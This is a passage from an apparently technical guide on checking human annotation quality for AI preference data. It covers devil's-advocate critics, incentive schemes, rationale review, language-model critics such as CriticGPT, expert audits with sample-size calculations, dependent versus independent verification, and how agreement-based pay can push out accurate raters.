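Other results are more favorable to using a devil's advocate. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that groups were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing option when they combined real differences of opinion with a devil's advocate. In an experiment with 25 planning groups, *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, in which the challenger also proposes an alternative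 plan. Groups with a devil's advocate identified better assumptions but took longer to finish.

These experiments apply only partly to annotation. They measured how people thought, searched or invested, not whether they chose a correct label, and their participants discussed the problem in groups. Raters usually work alone, so the adjudicator, rather than other group members, might discount an objection.

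That makes the role easy to hide, because the adjudicator can read an unsigned objection without learning whether the critic believed it or had been told to write it. Nemeth's second experiment suggests that this could work. Its "sincere" dissenter was also an accomplice, typing the same script as the devil's advocates, so the difference in results came from what the group believed about the dissenter. But if every item arrives with an objection, adjudicators will soon guess that critics have been told to object.

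Rotating the critic's role among raters has less support. Rotation should keep one critic's blind spots from affecting every item, and it makes an objection harder to attribute to a known contrarian, but no study of annotation seems to have compared rotating critics with permanent ones.

Recruiting people who sincerely disagree means that no rater has to pretend, but the developer has to know which difference between raters matters. People who distrust AI might be good critics of a model's drafts, since they caught more wrong drafts in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. A recruited dissenter's label is an honest judgement and can count as a vote, but if one in three raters holds a view that 10% of users hold, the labels will overstate its popularity.

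Collecting the dissenter's label before any discussion also seems wise. Carro and colleagues found that when similar judges deliberated, minority judges who were right gave in more often than minority judges who were wrong switched to the correct answer. This happened even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. A weighted vote was the best way to combine human judges' opinions, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% after a debate.

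### Paying for confirmed faults

An assigned critic may not try very hard. *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, argues that devil's advocates have little to gain from pressing their case and often fail to challenge a consensus vigorously. Paying raters for each confirmed fault would give them a reason to try harder, but no published experiment appears to have tested this. Too many objections may be a larger incentive problem than too little effort.

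Suppose the critic in the worked example earns $1 for each objection the adjudicator upholds. The adjudicator upholds 54 justified objections and 9 mistaken ones, so the critic earns $63. The critic would earn $180 by objecting to all 1,000 labels, and half of that would come from correct labels that the adjudicator wrongly changed. Rewarding only upheld objections therefore doesn't prevent mistaken ones as long as the adjudicator makes mistakes.

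A charge for rejected objections does, and the developer can calculate how large it should be. If removing a wrong label is worth five adjudications, an objection is worthwhile only when the chance that the label is wrong exceeds 30%. This is the adjudicator's 10% error rate plus one-fifth for the cost of the adjudication. At exactly 30%, the adjudicator would uphold the objection with probability

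0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

A charge of about 52 cents makes the critic indifferent at that point, because 0.34 × $1 is roughly 0.66 × $0.52. The original critic would then earn about $18 from the 150 objections, while someone who objected to everything would lose about $246.

In practice, the developer would pay the critic by the hour and deduct the charge only from a bonus, so that no critic ends up owing money. A cap on objections is simpler. A critic who can challenge at most 15 of every 100 labels has to choose the most doubtful ones. Both schemes assume critics respond to incentives, but the small bonus Beck and colleagues offered for checking drafts had no measurable effect.

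### Judging the reasons behind labels

A pipeline can also have every rater critique the annotations. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence supports, contradicts or leaves open the second. Annotators could choose more than one label and wrote a short reason for each, giving 1,933 reasons in all. At least a month later, each annotator judged whether every reason made sense, including those they had written themselves, without being shown who wrote it.

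The annotators rejected or doubted 11% of their own reasons, and 17% of reasons were approved by fewer than two of the other three annotators. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still approved of their reasons. By this standard, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors. Many items kept more than one label, so the method can separate mistakes from legitimate differences of opinion. This would be useful for preference data, where a majority vote treats both the same way.

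Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after annotators withdrew their own bad labels, and to 0.69 when the researchers kept only labels whose reasons colleagues had approved. Part of that increase is automatic, because removing unusual labels raises agreement among those that remain.

Colleagues' judgements were only slightly better than simple counting at finding errors. Of the 100 labels whose reasons colleagues supported least, 47 were errors. Ranking labels by how many of the four annotators had chosen them found 42, GPT-4 found 46, and random selection would have found about 15. However, the researchers counted only errors that the original annotators later recognised. If all four still believed the same mistaken reason, the label was not counted as an error, so the method could miss the shared errors that a critic is supposed to find.

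The second round took each annotator about 15 hours, on top of 26 for the first. It added 60 hours in total, or about 28 minutes for each error found. Writing a reason for every label would also add time to most preference pipelines.

Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues designed *MicroTalk* because majority voting fails on items that most crowd workers get wrong. Workers answer a question, justify the answer, read an opposing argument from another worker and can then change their minds. *Cicero* (2018) extends this to a discussion over several turns. On a task about relations between entities in a text, such as people and places, discussion raised individual workers' accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for a single counterargument. These questions had correct answers, and the gain might be smaller for preferences. As with drafts, the developer should keep the workers' first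 answers.

### Language models as critics

A language model can check every item for faults at little cost. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out errors in answers, mainly computer code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). It caught more of the deliberately inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, and the contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique. But it also reported more nonexistent bugs. When contractors edited the model's critiques, the results were about as thorough as the model's own and contained fewer nonexistent problems.

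The researchers then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem and a person reviewed the answer, the problem substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. In a separate test without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers.

The 24% applies only to answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% applies to answers in general, so the critic did not necessarily find four times as many faults. If it had flagged a quarter of the answers, reviewing only those would have found as many problems as rating all the answers again, with a quarter of the human reviews. The critic saves reviews in the same way in the worked example.

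Newer critics have access to more context and can run code. Trębacz and colleagues report that when OpenAI's code reviewer comments on a change, the programmer revises the code 52.7% of the time. If every revision meant the comment was justified, this share would be higher than the critic's 40% in the worked example. They chose to let the reviewer miss some faults in return for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a noisy tool. Faults in code are also easier to confirm than faults in an essay or advice.

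A model critic that reviews every item can itself cause raters to make the same errors. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce new, consistent biases into labels while removing old ones. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how AI help affects raters' errors, from 416 people and 3,957 safety-related items. On items that Claude Sonnet got wrong, a majority of three unassisted raters was right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% when raters saw candidate answers from Sonnet. Sonnet proposed answers instead of criticising them, and the researchers did not claim to have proven that its help caused the difference. But a critique that names the better answer could influence raters in the same way.

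A developer can limit this by collecting blind labels first and showing the model's critique only to the adjudicator. Choosing a critic unlike whatever produced the labels also helps. In Shi and colleagues' data, the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini correlated at 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and a model. If an AI judge supplied the labels, a human critic would therefore be more likely than a second model to notice its mistakes, but would take longer to read all the labels.

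## Expert checks on a sample of labels

In an audit, an expert checks a random sample of the finished labels, whether or not anyone has questioned them. An audit can therefore catch mistakes that would otherwise stay in the data because a critic, who chooses which labels to challenge, overlooked them. The expert comes from outside the group of raters, and if the expert doesn't share the cause of their mistake, the expert's label will differ from theirs. The audit doesn't make the raters' own errors more independent.

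Correcting the sampled labels barely improves the dataset. Suppose five raters judged each of 10,000 pairs of answers, and the majority label is wrong for 15% of them, as in the earlier example of correlated errors. An expert who checks 400 randomly chosen pairs should find about 60 wrong labels. Correcting those leaves about 1,440 of the original 1,500 errors.

The 60 errors are more useful as evidence about the remaining labels. If the raters wrongly chose the longer answer in 48 of them, the developer has reason to suspect that the raters share a preference for longer answers, and can look for its cause in the guideline and relabel the comparisons it affected.

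### Drawing the sample and comparing the labels

The developer first draws items at random from the whole batch, because errors often cluster. Checking items in the order in which raters labelled them would be easier, but it can bias the results. The US National Center for Health Statistics tried checking items one by one and stopping once the verdict was clear. Harris explains in *An Overview of the Quality Control Program* that items late in a batch then had no chance of selection, which biased the estimated error rate. The centre instead sampled in stages and spread each stage over the entire batch.

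A developer can also draw a separate random sample from each rater's or vendor's work. In 2011, Statistics Sweden adopted a routine that requires a second coder to recode at least 5% of manually coded survey answers. Svensson notes in *Coding of survey responses* that the agency often needs a larger share to measure every coder's error rate. If a preference dataset contains many comparisons for the same prompt, sampling prompts is safer than sampling comparisons, because raters may repeat one mistake across all the answers to a prompt.

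The sample must include items on which the raters were unanimous, because these can contain a large share of the errors and checks triggered by disagreement never reach them. For years, the US centre had three people independently assign medical codes to the same sample of records and treated the majority code as correct. In a study of death records, all three coders agreed in 90.3% of cases. The unanimous code was right 98.5% of the time, while a code chosen by only two coders was right just under 80% of the time. Overall, the majority code was right in about 97% of cases.

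Unanimous codes were therefore far more reliable than non-unanimous majority codes, but they were also about ten times as common. Harris's figures imply that roughly two-fifths of the wrong majority codes were unanimous.

Automated checks miss some errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from European heart-disease guidelines and uses a model to verify each claim. The verifier accepted 14,274 claims. A blind expert review of 100 of them found errors in two of the 89 chosen at random and three of the 11 that a second AI judge had disputed. Because the sample deliberately included extra disputed claims, the raw error rate of 5% was too high. Weighting the two groups by their share of all accepted claims gave 3.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 6.7%.

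The experts found five errors, all small departures from the guideline, and no invented medical content. Two answers, for example, gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. Errors like these are easy to miss unless someone checks the source.

After the developer draws the sample, the expert labels each item without seeing the raters' labels or how many raters agreed. The developer then compares the expert's labels with the raters'. Where they differ, the expert may be wrong, and Statistics Sweden's routine requires a separate reconciliation step to decide on the correct code. The developer should also keep the expert's original blind labels, because reconciliation revisits only the disagreements. The expert may withdraw a correct objection during this step, but won't re-examine items on which the expert and the raters made the same error.

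Finally, the developer has to decide what caused each confirmed error. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) describes a review of industry coding for a labour survey, in which only about 24% of the errors were entirely the coder's fault. Most came from the classification itself or the aids that coders used to apply it, so retraining or dismissing coders would have left most of the problem in place. The agency responded by clarifying its instructions.

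### How many labels to check

If an expert checks m randomly chosen labels and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be above zero. With an error rate of p, the chance of finding no errors is (1−p)^m. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

(1−p)^m = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/m

If experts find no errors in a sample of 100 labels, they can be 95% confident that at most about 3% of labels are wrong. This limit is the error rate p that solves (1−p)^100 = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1−p is close to −p when p is small, so p is about 3/100.

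Estimating an error rate precisely takes more checking than setting an upper bound. To estimate a rate near p to within a margin h, again with 95% confidence, the expert must check about

m = 1.96² × p(1−p) / h²

labels. For a rate of 5% and a margin of two percentage points, this gives 456.

| Labels checked | Upper bound if none is wrong | Margin around an estimate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | ±4.3 points |
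| 200 | 1.5% | ±3.0 points |
| 460 | 0.65% | ±2.0 points |
| 1,800 | 0.17% | ±1.0 point |

The formula for the margin is an approximation that works poorly when errors are rare and the sample is small. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, recommend exact calculations instead. For a margin of two points at a 5% error rate, their method requires 443 checks for a dataset of 3,380 sentences and 501 for one of 24,799. The second dataset is seven times as large but needs only 13% more checks. A rule such as "check 5% of the labels" therefore makes little statistical sense, because it requires 50 checks for a batch of 1,000 and 5,000 for a batch of 100,000.

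Published datasets usually fall short of these numbers. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) surveys 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Of those with human annotators, 18% reported an error rate. When someone checked only a subset, the median sample size was 200, and none of the papers gave a statistical reason for its sample size.

A sample large enough to estimate the overall error rate may be too small to reveal a particular shared error. If a gap in the guideline makes 1% of all labels wrong, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of those labels. A sample of 400 would contain four on average, which might be enough for someone to notice what they have in common. The sample sizes in the table apply separately to each group the developer wants to measure, so estimating the error rates of two vendors to within two percentage points takes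 about 920 checks.

Developers who only need to decide whether to accept a batch need fewer checks. In acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing, the expert checks a fixed number of items and rejects the batch if too many are wrong. For example, the expert might check 305 labels and reject the batch if more than ten are wrong. A batch with 2% errors would then pass about 95% of the time, and one with 5% errors about 10%.

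The expert can check even fewer labels by stopping once the result is clear. Klie and colleagues simulated this on a dataset of film reviews in which 2% of the labels were wrong. With a target much like the one above, the expert needed 155 checks on average, compared with 305 for the fixed sample. The reduction is smaller when the true error rate lies between the acceptable and unacceptable levels, because the expert then needs more checks to reach a verdict. The verdict on the batch also doesn't provide a precise error rate.

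An ordinary confidence interval is unreliable if the developer recalculates it after every expert check and stops as soon as it looks satisfactory, because each recalculation is another chance to get a misleading result. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) uses intervals that remain valid whenever the auditor stops. In a test on 33,403 species labels for wildlife records from Kenya, its method needed a median of 603 expert checks to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points, while an earlier method with the same guarantee needed 4,021.

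Most of the saving comes from how the method chooses which records to check next. After each check, it predicts how an expert would correct the remaining labels, and it favours large groups of records where those predictions are uncertain. It weights each result inversely to its chance of selection, so concentrating on uncertain groups doesn't bias the estimate. If the predictions are poor, the audit takes longer, but the interval is still valid.

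Lin and colleagues also show that an error rate can be the wrong thing to measure. Conservation projects receive payments that depend on species diversity. Mistaking a cow for a lion adds a rare species, while confusing two common, closely related species changes the diversity score little. The experts' corrections reduced the score from 8.16 to 4.94. For preference data, a developer might similarly check more comparisons about medicine than about poetry, because a reward model that favours wrong medical advice does more harm than one that favours bad poems.

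A large sample doesn't help if the person checking it misses errors. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* reports three error rates for TACRED, a dataset of relationships mentioned in text. Its creators inspected 300 labels and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Other researchers studied an unrepresentative sample and estimated about 50%. A later team rechecked every label and found that 23.9% were wrong.

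The survey cites this as a reason to use larger samples. But if 23.9% of the labels were wrong, a random sample of 300 should have contained about 72 errors, and the creators found only about 20. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap. The later team must have applied a stricter standard or noticed errors that the creators overlooked, so checking more labels in the same way would have made the creators' estimate more precise but still too low.

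### Whether the checker should see the label

In dependent verification, the checker decides whether an existing label is correct. In independent verification, the checker labels the item without seeing what anyone else chose. Dependent verification is faster, but it exposes the checker to the same kind of anchoring that a model's draft does. Statistical agencies measured this effect decades before language models existed.

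Harris reports that in some studies at the US Census Bureau and the National Center for Health Statistics, dependent verifiers passed up to 70% of wrong codes but almost never changed a correct code to a wrong one. Almost all their mistakes therefore lowered the measured error rate. If 15% of labels are wrong and the checker passes 70% of those, the audit will show an error rate of 4.5%.

When a verifier misses errors, an acceptance test can pass batches it should reject. One of the centre's plans was to check 90 records and accept the batch if no more than seven were wrong. Under that plan, a batch with 14% of its codes wrong passes only 5% of the time if the verifier catches every error, but 71% of the time if the verifier misses half of them.

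Lyberg describes a detailed evaluation of dependent verification in Sweden's 1965 census. Three especially skilled coders independently recoded a sample of census forms that verifiers had already reviewed. The researchers treated the code chosen by at least two of the three as correct, then counted how many errors the verifiers had removed. These are the results for one part of the sample:

| Variable | Original codes wrong | Wrong codes before review | Wrong codes after review | Errors removed |
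|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship to head of household | 1.6% | 19 | 9 | 53% |
| Industry | 14.6% | 80 | 53 | 34% |

Review was least effective for industry codes, which needed it most because they were much harder to assign. The whole verification operation cost more than 20% as much as the original coding. Lyberg points out that the figures may make review look less effective than it was, because when the skilled coders split two to one, the researchers counted an original code as wrong even if it matched the third coder's choice. Even allowing for this, review left many errors uncorrected, and by 1986 Statistics Sweden had largely switched to independent verification.

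Dependent verification is still useful because it is quick, cheap and easy to organise, and supervisors learn about a struggling coder sooner. Harris adds that it works better for simple facts such as age and sex than for medical codes, which require judgement. A preference label is closer to a medical code. An expert who sees that five raters preferred the second answer can easily think of reasons why they were right.

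In *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation*, Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman (2024) compared the two arrangements by asking 24 geography students to find and outline small solar panels in aerial images of the Negev desert. Half worked in teams of three whose members labelled the images separately and then took a majority vote. In the other teams, one student labelled the images, a second corrected the result and a third corrected it again.

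With separate labelling, the share of marked objects that were panels was three percentage points higher, and for outlines, the share of the marked area that belonged to a panel was 12 points higher. Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues suggest that the reviewers hesitated to delete a colleague's labels and may have added doubtful ones to justify their role. The size of these differences is uncertain because each arrangement had only four teams.

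Separate labelling did not reduce the number of panels that teams missed. The researchers attribute this to panels that were hard for everyone to see because they were in shadow or barely stood out from the ground. The researchers could count the misses only because several specialists who knew the area had agreed on a reference set.

A developer can reduce the extra cost of independent verification. In 1982, the US centre switched from three coders to two and called in an adjudicator only when they disagreed. Its earlier data suggested that this would happen in about 7% of cases. Harris calculated that the final codes would still be right about 97% of the time if the adjudicator was right in 80% of the disputed cases. The centre also checked fewer records. For death records, it cut the sample from each batch from 900 to 90. Together, the changes reduced the resources it spent measuring the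 quality of three coding operations by 75%.

The smaller samples made it harder to detect bad batches. A batch with 10% errors had almost no chance of passing the old test but a 30% chance of passing the new one. Harris considered this acceptable because the coders' error rates had stayed around 3% for years. A new preference project, with a new guideline and newly trained raters, has no such record.

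### From the sample to the whole dataset

An audited sample can correct an average for the entire dataset, even though the expert has seen only a small part of it. The developer calculates the average from the raters' labels, then subtracts the average difference between the raters and the expert on the audited items:

corrected average = (raters' average on all items) − (average of raters' label minus expert's label on audited items)

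Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to many other statistics, such as medians and regression coefficients, using a model's predictions in place of the raters' labels. The method assumes that the expert's labels are correct and that the audited items are representative, but it makes no assumptions about how the predictions go wrong.

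Suppose the developer in the earlier example wants to know how often the longer answer is better. The raters chose it in 62% of the 10,000 comparisons. Among the 400 audited comparisons, they chose the longer answer in 48 cases where the expert chose the shorter one, and made the opposite mistake in 12. The average difference is (48 − 12)/400, or nine percentage points, and subtracting it from 62% gives a corrected figure of 53%.

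The 95% confidence interval is

corrected average ± 1.96 × √(σd²/m + σf²/N)

where σd² is the variance of the differences on the m audited items and σf² is the variance of the raters' labels on all N items. In the example, this gives a margin of 3.8 percentage points. Using the expert's 400 labels alone would give 4.9. The raters' labels are therefore still useful despite their bias, since an expert working without them would have to check about 660 comparisons to reach the same precision. The more accurate the raters are, the less the differences vary and the more expert work their labels save.

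The correction applies only to the average, so about 1,440 of the 9,600 unaudited labels are still wrong. Svensson makes the same distinction for official statistics, where an agency can either correct the sampled records or use them to adjust the published totals. Svensson prefers adjusting the totals, which makes sense for an agency that mainly publishes totals.

Errors in individual records can matter later, even for an agency. Lyberg notes that mistakes often cancel out in overall tables, because coders wrongly leave some people out of a category and wrongly put others in. The mistakes don't cancel when researchers use the records to track changes or to find particular people, such as miners and stone-cutters for a study of lung disease. In an early Swedish labour survey, only 40% of the apparent moves between major occupational groups were real, and coding errors produced the rest.

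Training a reward model is more like these uses than like publishing a table. The model learns from individual comparisons, so knowing that the raters chose the longer answer nine percentage points too often doesn't stop it from learning their preference for length. To prevent this, the developer has to change the labels or collect new ones.

The audit can show where relabelling would be most useful. In the example, the raters chose the longer answer in 248 of the audited comparisons and were wrong in 48 of them, or 19%. When they chose the shorter answer, they were wrong 8% of the time. Relabelling every comparison in which they chose the longer answer would cover 62% of the dataset and about 80% of the errors. If the audit also showed that most of these errors involved factual claims, the developer could relabel far fewer comparisons. The new raters would need a corrected guideline.

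MedCalc-Bench tests whether language models can calculate medical risk scores from patients' notes. Its creators produced the labels by using GPT-4 to extract the relevant facts from each note and a script to calculate the score. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) audited the test labels in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each score five times without seeing the original answer, and accepted a new label only if at least four of the five results agreed. They concluded that at least 27% of the 1,047 test labels were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the note.

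Three physicians then recalculated 50 of the scores, in most cases without seeing either label. The original labels matched the physicians' answers 20% of the time, and the new ones 74%. Scoring leading models against the original labels had underestimated their accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points. Ye and colleagues also trained two copies of a model, one with each set of labels. The copy trained on the new labels was 13.5 points more accurate on the items physicians had labelled.

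Ye and colleagues chose the 50 items from those where the old and new labels differed most, so the 20% figure doesn't describe the whole benchmark. This was an efficient use of the physicians' time, but no physician recalculated a score on which the labels agreed. If GPT-4 and Gemini misread a note in the same way, the resulting error is still in the benchmark. Having physicians check even 100 randomly chosen items with matching labels would have put an upper limit on how common such errors are.

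### When the expert is wrong

Experts make mistakes too, and the consequences depend on whether they make the same ones as the raters. If the raters' labels and the expert's are each wrong on 5% of items, and the errors are independent, the expert will disagree with 9.5% of the raters' labels. Counting every disagreement as a rater's mistake would then give nearly twice the true error rate.

When the expert's errors are correlated with the raters', an audit can produce an accurate error rate while misidentifying which labels are wrong. Suppose the raters' majority is wrong on 15% of items and the expert on 10%, with an error correlation of 0.3. Both are then wrong on about 4.7% of items, and if there are only two possible labels, they disagree on 15.6%. This disagreement rate is close to the true error rate of 15%, but the expert has missed almost a third of the wrong labels, and about a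 third of the disagreements are the expert's own mistakes.

In British tests of occupational coding, according to Lyberg, an expert reviewed codes on which several coders had agreed and judged the majority code wrong in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. This is some evidence that coders can agree on a wrong code. But there was only one expert, and an expert who erred on 1% of the codes would produce a similar figure even if every majority code had been right.

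Experts are also often inconsistent with themselves. During an evaluation of Sweden's 1970 census, five expert coders, whose codes defined the right answer for everyone else, coded the same material twice, and their two attempts differed considerably. Lyberg concluded that in complex coding there are no experts, in the sense of people who are always right.

Experience alone doesn't guarantee better labels. In the solar panel experiment, six students who had worked on professional image-labelling projects for an average of 22 months were no more accurate than the others. When Blushtein-Livnon and colleagues counted the experienced students' votes twice, the share of the outlined area that belonged to a panel fell by ten percentage points. The task needed only a few hours of training, so the result is weak evidence about fields such as medicine, where specialists know facts that other people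 don't. It is still a reason to test experts on items with verifiable answers before relying on them.

An expert can also miss the same errors the raters miss. Whoever wrote the guideline is the least likely to notice what it leaves out, but is often the most obvious choice of expert. In the cooked rice example, a guideline author who never thought of checking facts might also choose the long, wrong answer, and the audit would confirm the raters' mistake. An outside expert who works only from a short statement of what the labels should measure, and looks up factual claims, is more likely to catch the mistake.

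Some differences between the expert's labels and the raters' may then not be errors, because the raters may have followed instructions that the expert never saw. Lyberg gives Harris's example of a medical manual in which a certain diagnosis gets code 111, but a later instruction changes the code to 123 if a second diagnosis is also present. Two coders who stop reading too soon can outvote a third who follows the manual correctly, and an expert who doesn't know the later instruction would side with the two. During reconciliation, the expert should therefore have access to the guideline and judge whether it or the raters caused the difference.

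Some preference comparisons come down to taste, whereas Harris reports that 98% of medical descriptions led to a single correct code. An expert with unusual taste would count many reasonable preference labels as errors. For ambiguous items, *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* suggests asking only whether the label makes sense. A developer could require the expert to name a definite fault, such as a false claim that the raters overlooked, before counting a preference label as wrong. This reduces the influence of taste, but it also excludes errors of judgement that are harder to put into words.

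Having a second expert label part of the sample shows how much the experts disagree. If they disagree on 10% of the items and the raters' labels differ from the first expert's on 12%, the audit gives little basis for calling all 12% rater errors. The second expert should work without seeing the earlier labels and preferably have a different background. For a sample of 400 items, having the second expert label 100 adds a quarter to the cost of the expert labels.

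The supply of experts limits these checks. If an expert needs five minutes per comparison, an audit of 400 comparisons takes about 33 hours, while five raters spending two minutes each on all 10,000 comparisons take roughly 1,700 hours. The audit is practical when any careful reader can do the checking. It is harder when every subject needs its own specialist, because separate estimates for ten subjects take ten times as many checks.

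Lyberg argues that organisations often make the mistake of having their best coders review rather than code. Suppose one group of coders errs on 20% of items and another on 10%, and reviewers from either group catch half of the errors. If the weaker group codes and the stronger group reviews, 10% of the codes are still wrong, compared with 5% if the roles are reversed. Lyberg's evaluations found that the share of errors reviewers caught was fairly stable, but managers resisted having weaker coders check the work of stronger ones. For specialist subjects with few comparisons, a developer might therefore do better to have experts label every item.

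## What less correlated errors do to agreement scores, pay and rater selection

Expert labels are expensive, so managers often judge raters by how much they agree with one another, which costs nothing extra once several people have labelled the same items. Less correlated errors usually lower agreement. A developer who adopts one of the designs above and tracks only agreement may therefore conclude that the labels have become worse.

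### How better labels can get a lower score

Suppose raters choose between two answers, each answer is better half the time, and every rater is right on 80% of items. If their errors are independent, two raters are both right on 64% of items (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they agree on 68%. Two people guessing at random would agree on 50%. Cohen's kappa is the improvement over chance agreement divided by the largest possible improvement, which gives (0.68 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.36. A majority vote of three raters is right on 89.6% of items, because all three are right on 51.2% (0.8³) and exactly two are right on 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2).

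Suppose a common cause, such as a gap in the guideline, makes all the raters give the same label on half the items, and that label is right 80% of the time. Each rater is then as accurate as before. Raters always agree on this half and agree on 68% of the other half, so overall agreement rises to 84% and kappa to 0.68. A majority vote of three raters is right on 80% of the first half, the same as a single rater, and on 89.6% of the other half, or 84.8% overall. Any two raters are now both wrong on 12% of items (half of 20% plus half of 4%), so the earlier formula gives ρ = (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.5.

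| | Independent errors | Same label on half the items |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.5 |
| One rater right | 80% | 80% |
| Two raters agree | 68% | 84% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Majority of three right | 89.6% | 84.8% |

For any two raters who each err with probability p on two-way choices,

agreement = 1 − 2p(1−p)(1−ρ)

Agreement can therefore rise because raters make fewer errors or because they make the same ones. The correlated raters in the table have a kappa of 0.68, but so would independent raters who are each wrong on only 8.8% of items, and a majority vote of three such independent raters would be right 97.8% of the time. Kappa's correction for chance doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it removes only the agreement expected from how often raters use each label.

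The apparent loss, lower agreement, also takes fewer items to detect than the real gain, a more accurate majority. With conventional confidence, distinguishing 68% agreement from 84% takes about 110 items per group of raters. Distinguishing a majority that is right 89.6% of the time from one that is right 84.8% of the time takes about 760 per group, all with reference labels. A small pilot is therefore likely to reveal only the drop in agreement.

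### Selection and pay by agreement

Some platforms let clients automatically reject work based on agreement scores. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *HIT Review Policies* describes a policy that scores workers by how often they match the agreed answer and lets the client set a score below which the platform rejects their work. The document covers an older version of the platform's software interface, but the current documentation still includes the policy. In the document's example, three workers answer three questions. Two answer "coat" and one "sweater" to the first, two answer "blue" and one "green" to the second, and all three answer "large" to the third. One worker matches every agreed answer and scores 100%, while the other two score 66%. If the client had set the threshold at 70%, both would lose their pay, even if "sweater" and "green" were correct.

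A rule like this can remove the most accurate raters. Suppose 20% of comparisons pair a long, wrong answer with a short, correct one, as in the cooked rice example. Most raters always choose the long answer in these comparisons and are right on 95% of the others, so they are right on 76% overall. A few raters check facts and are right on 90% of both kinds. If the majority of a large panel is wrong on the first kind and right on the rest, a typical rater agrees with it on 96% of comparisons and a fact-checker on only 74%, so requiring 80% agreement would remove every fact-checker.

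Removing fact-checkers also removes the disagreement that could reveal a problem. If one rater in five was a fact-checker, at least one member of a five-person panel would have voted for the short answer on about 63% of the misleading comparisons, and an adjudicator could have reviewed those cases. Without fact-checkers, the panel unanimously chooses the wrong answer on every misleading comparison.

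Fact-checkers who want to stay can learn to predict the majority. If 80% of colleagues choose the long answer, a fact-checker who also chooses it is four times as likely to match a randomly chosen colleague as one who chooses the other answer.

*Taking a HIT* (McInnis, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) analysed 1,092 comments from 391 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, of which 437 concerned rejected work. Workers lost pay, time and reputation when their work was rejected. To reduce that risk, they avoided unfamiliar clients and preferred short tasks with concrete standards. Avoiding rejection also took effort that they could have put into the work. The comments covered rejection for any reason, so we can't tell from them how often workers guess the majority's answer.

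A damaged reputation can be hard to repair. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) estimates that workers spend about 2.25 months of full-time effort on poorly paid tasks to earn the qualifications that better-paid tasks require. A worker who has spent that long building a record has good reason not to risk it by choosing a label that few other raters would choose.

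Pressure to agree can also come from colleagues. The Guardian journalist Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates Google's AI products, for an article that Casilli (2025) reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. One rater said that raters who disagreed had to hold consensus meetings, where the more domineering one bullied the other into changing their answers. This is one person's account, and Google told the newspaper that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms or models. Schaekermann and colleagues (2018) studied deliberation among crowd workers. They accept that discussion can improve answers but argue that it should not always end in consensus, because disagreement carries information.

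Agreement targets have a similar effect on whole teams. If a contract required a kappa of at least 0.6, the developer would accept a batch from the correlated raters in the table and refuse one from the independent raters. The vendor could most easily fix this by training everyone to settle doubtful cases the same way, which raises agreement whether or not that way is right. Managers of separate teams can cause the same problem by editing the guidelines until the teams agree. In the earlier example of two guidelines with opposite gaps, replacing guideline B with guideline A would raise agreement between the teams from 66% to 70%, but it would also raise the share of items on which raters from both teams are wrong from 3% to 5%.

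Disagreement between raters costs a developer money even if the developer ignores agreement targets. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Review Policy Use Cases* describes a task in which two workers categorise a product and a third does so only if they disagree. With the raters in the table, 32% of items would need a third label if errors were independent, instead of 16%. For every 1,000 items, the developer would buy 160 more labels and get 48 fewer wrong results.

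### When low agreement is a real warning

If errors are independent, agreement ranks raters correctly. A rater who is right with probability a agrees with a colleague who is right 80% of the time on

0.8a + 0.2(1−a) = 0.2 + 0.6a

of items. That is 74% for a rater with 90% accuracy and 50% for one who guesses. Reducing shared errors therefore lowers agreement scores but makes them a better guide to who is accurate.

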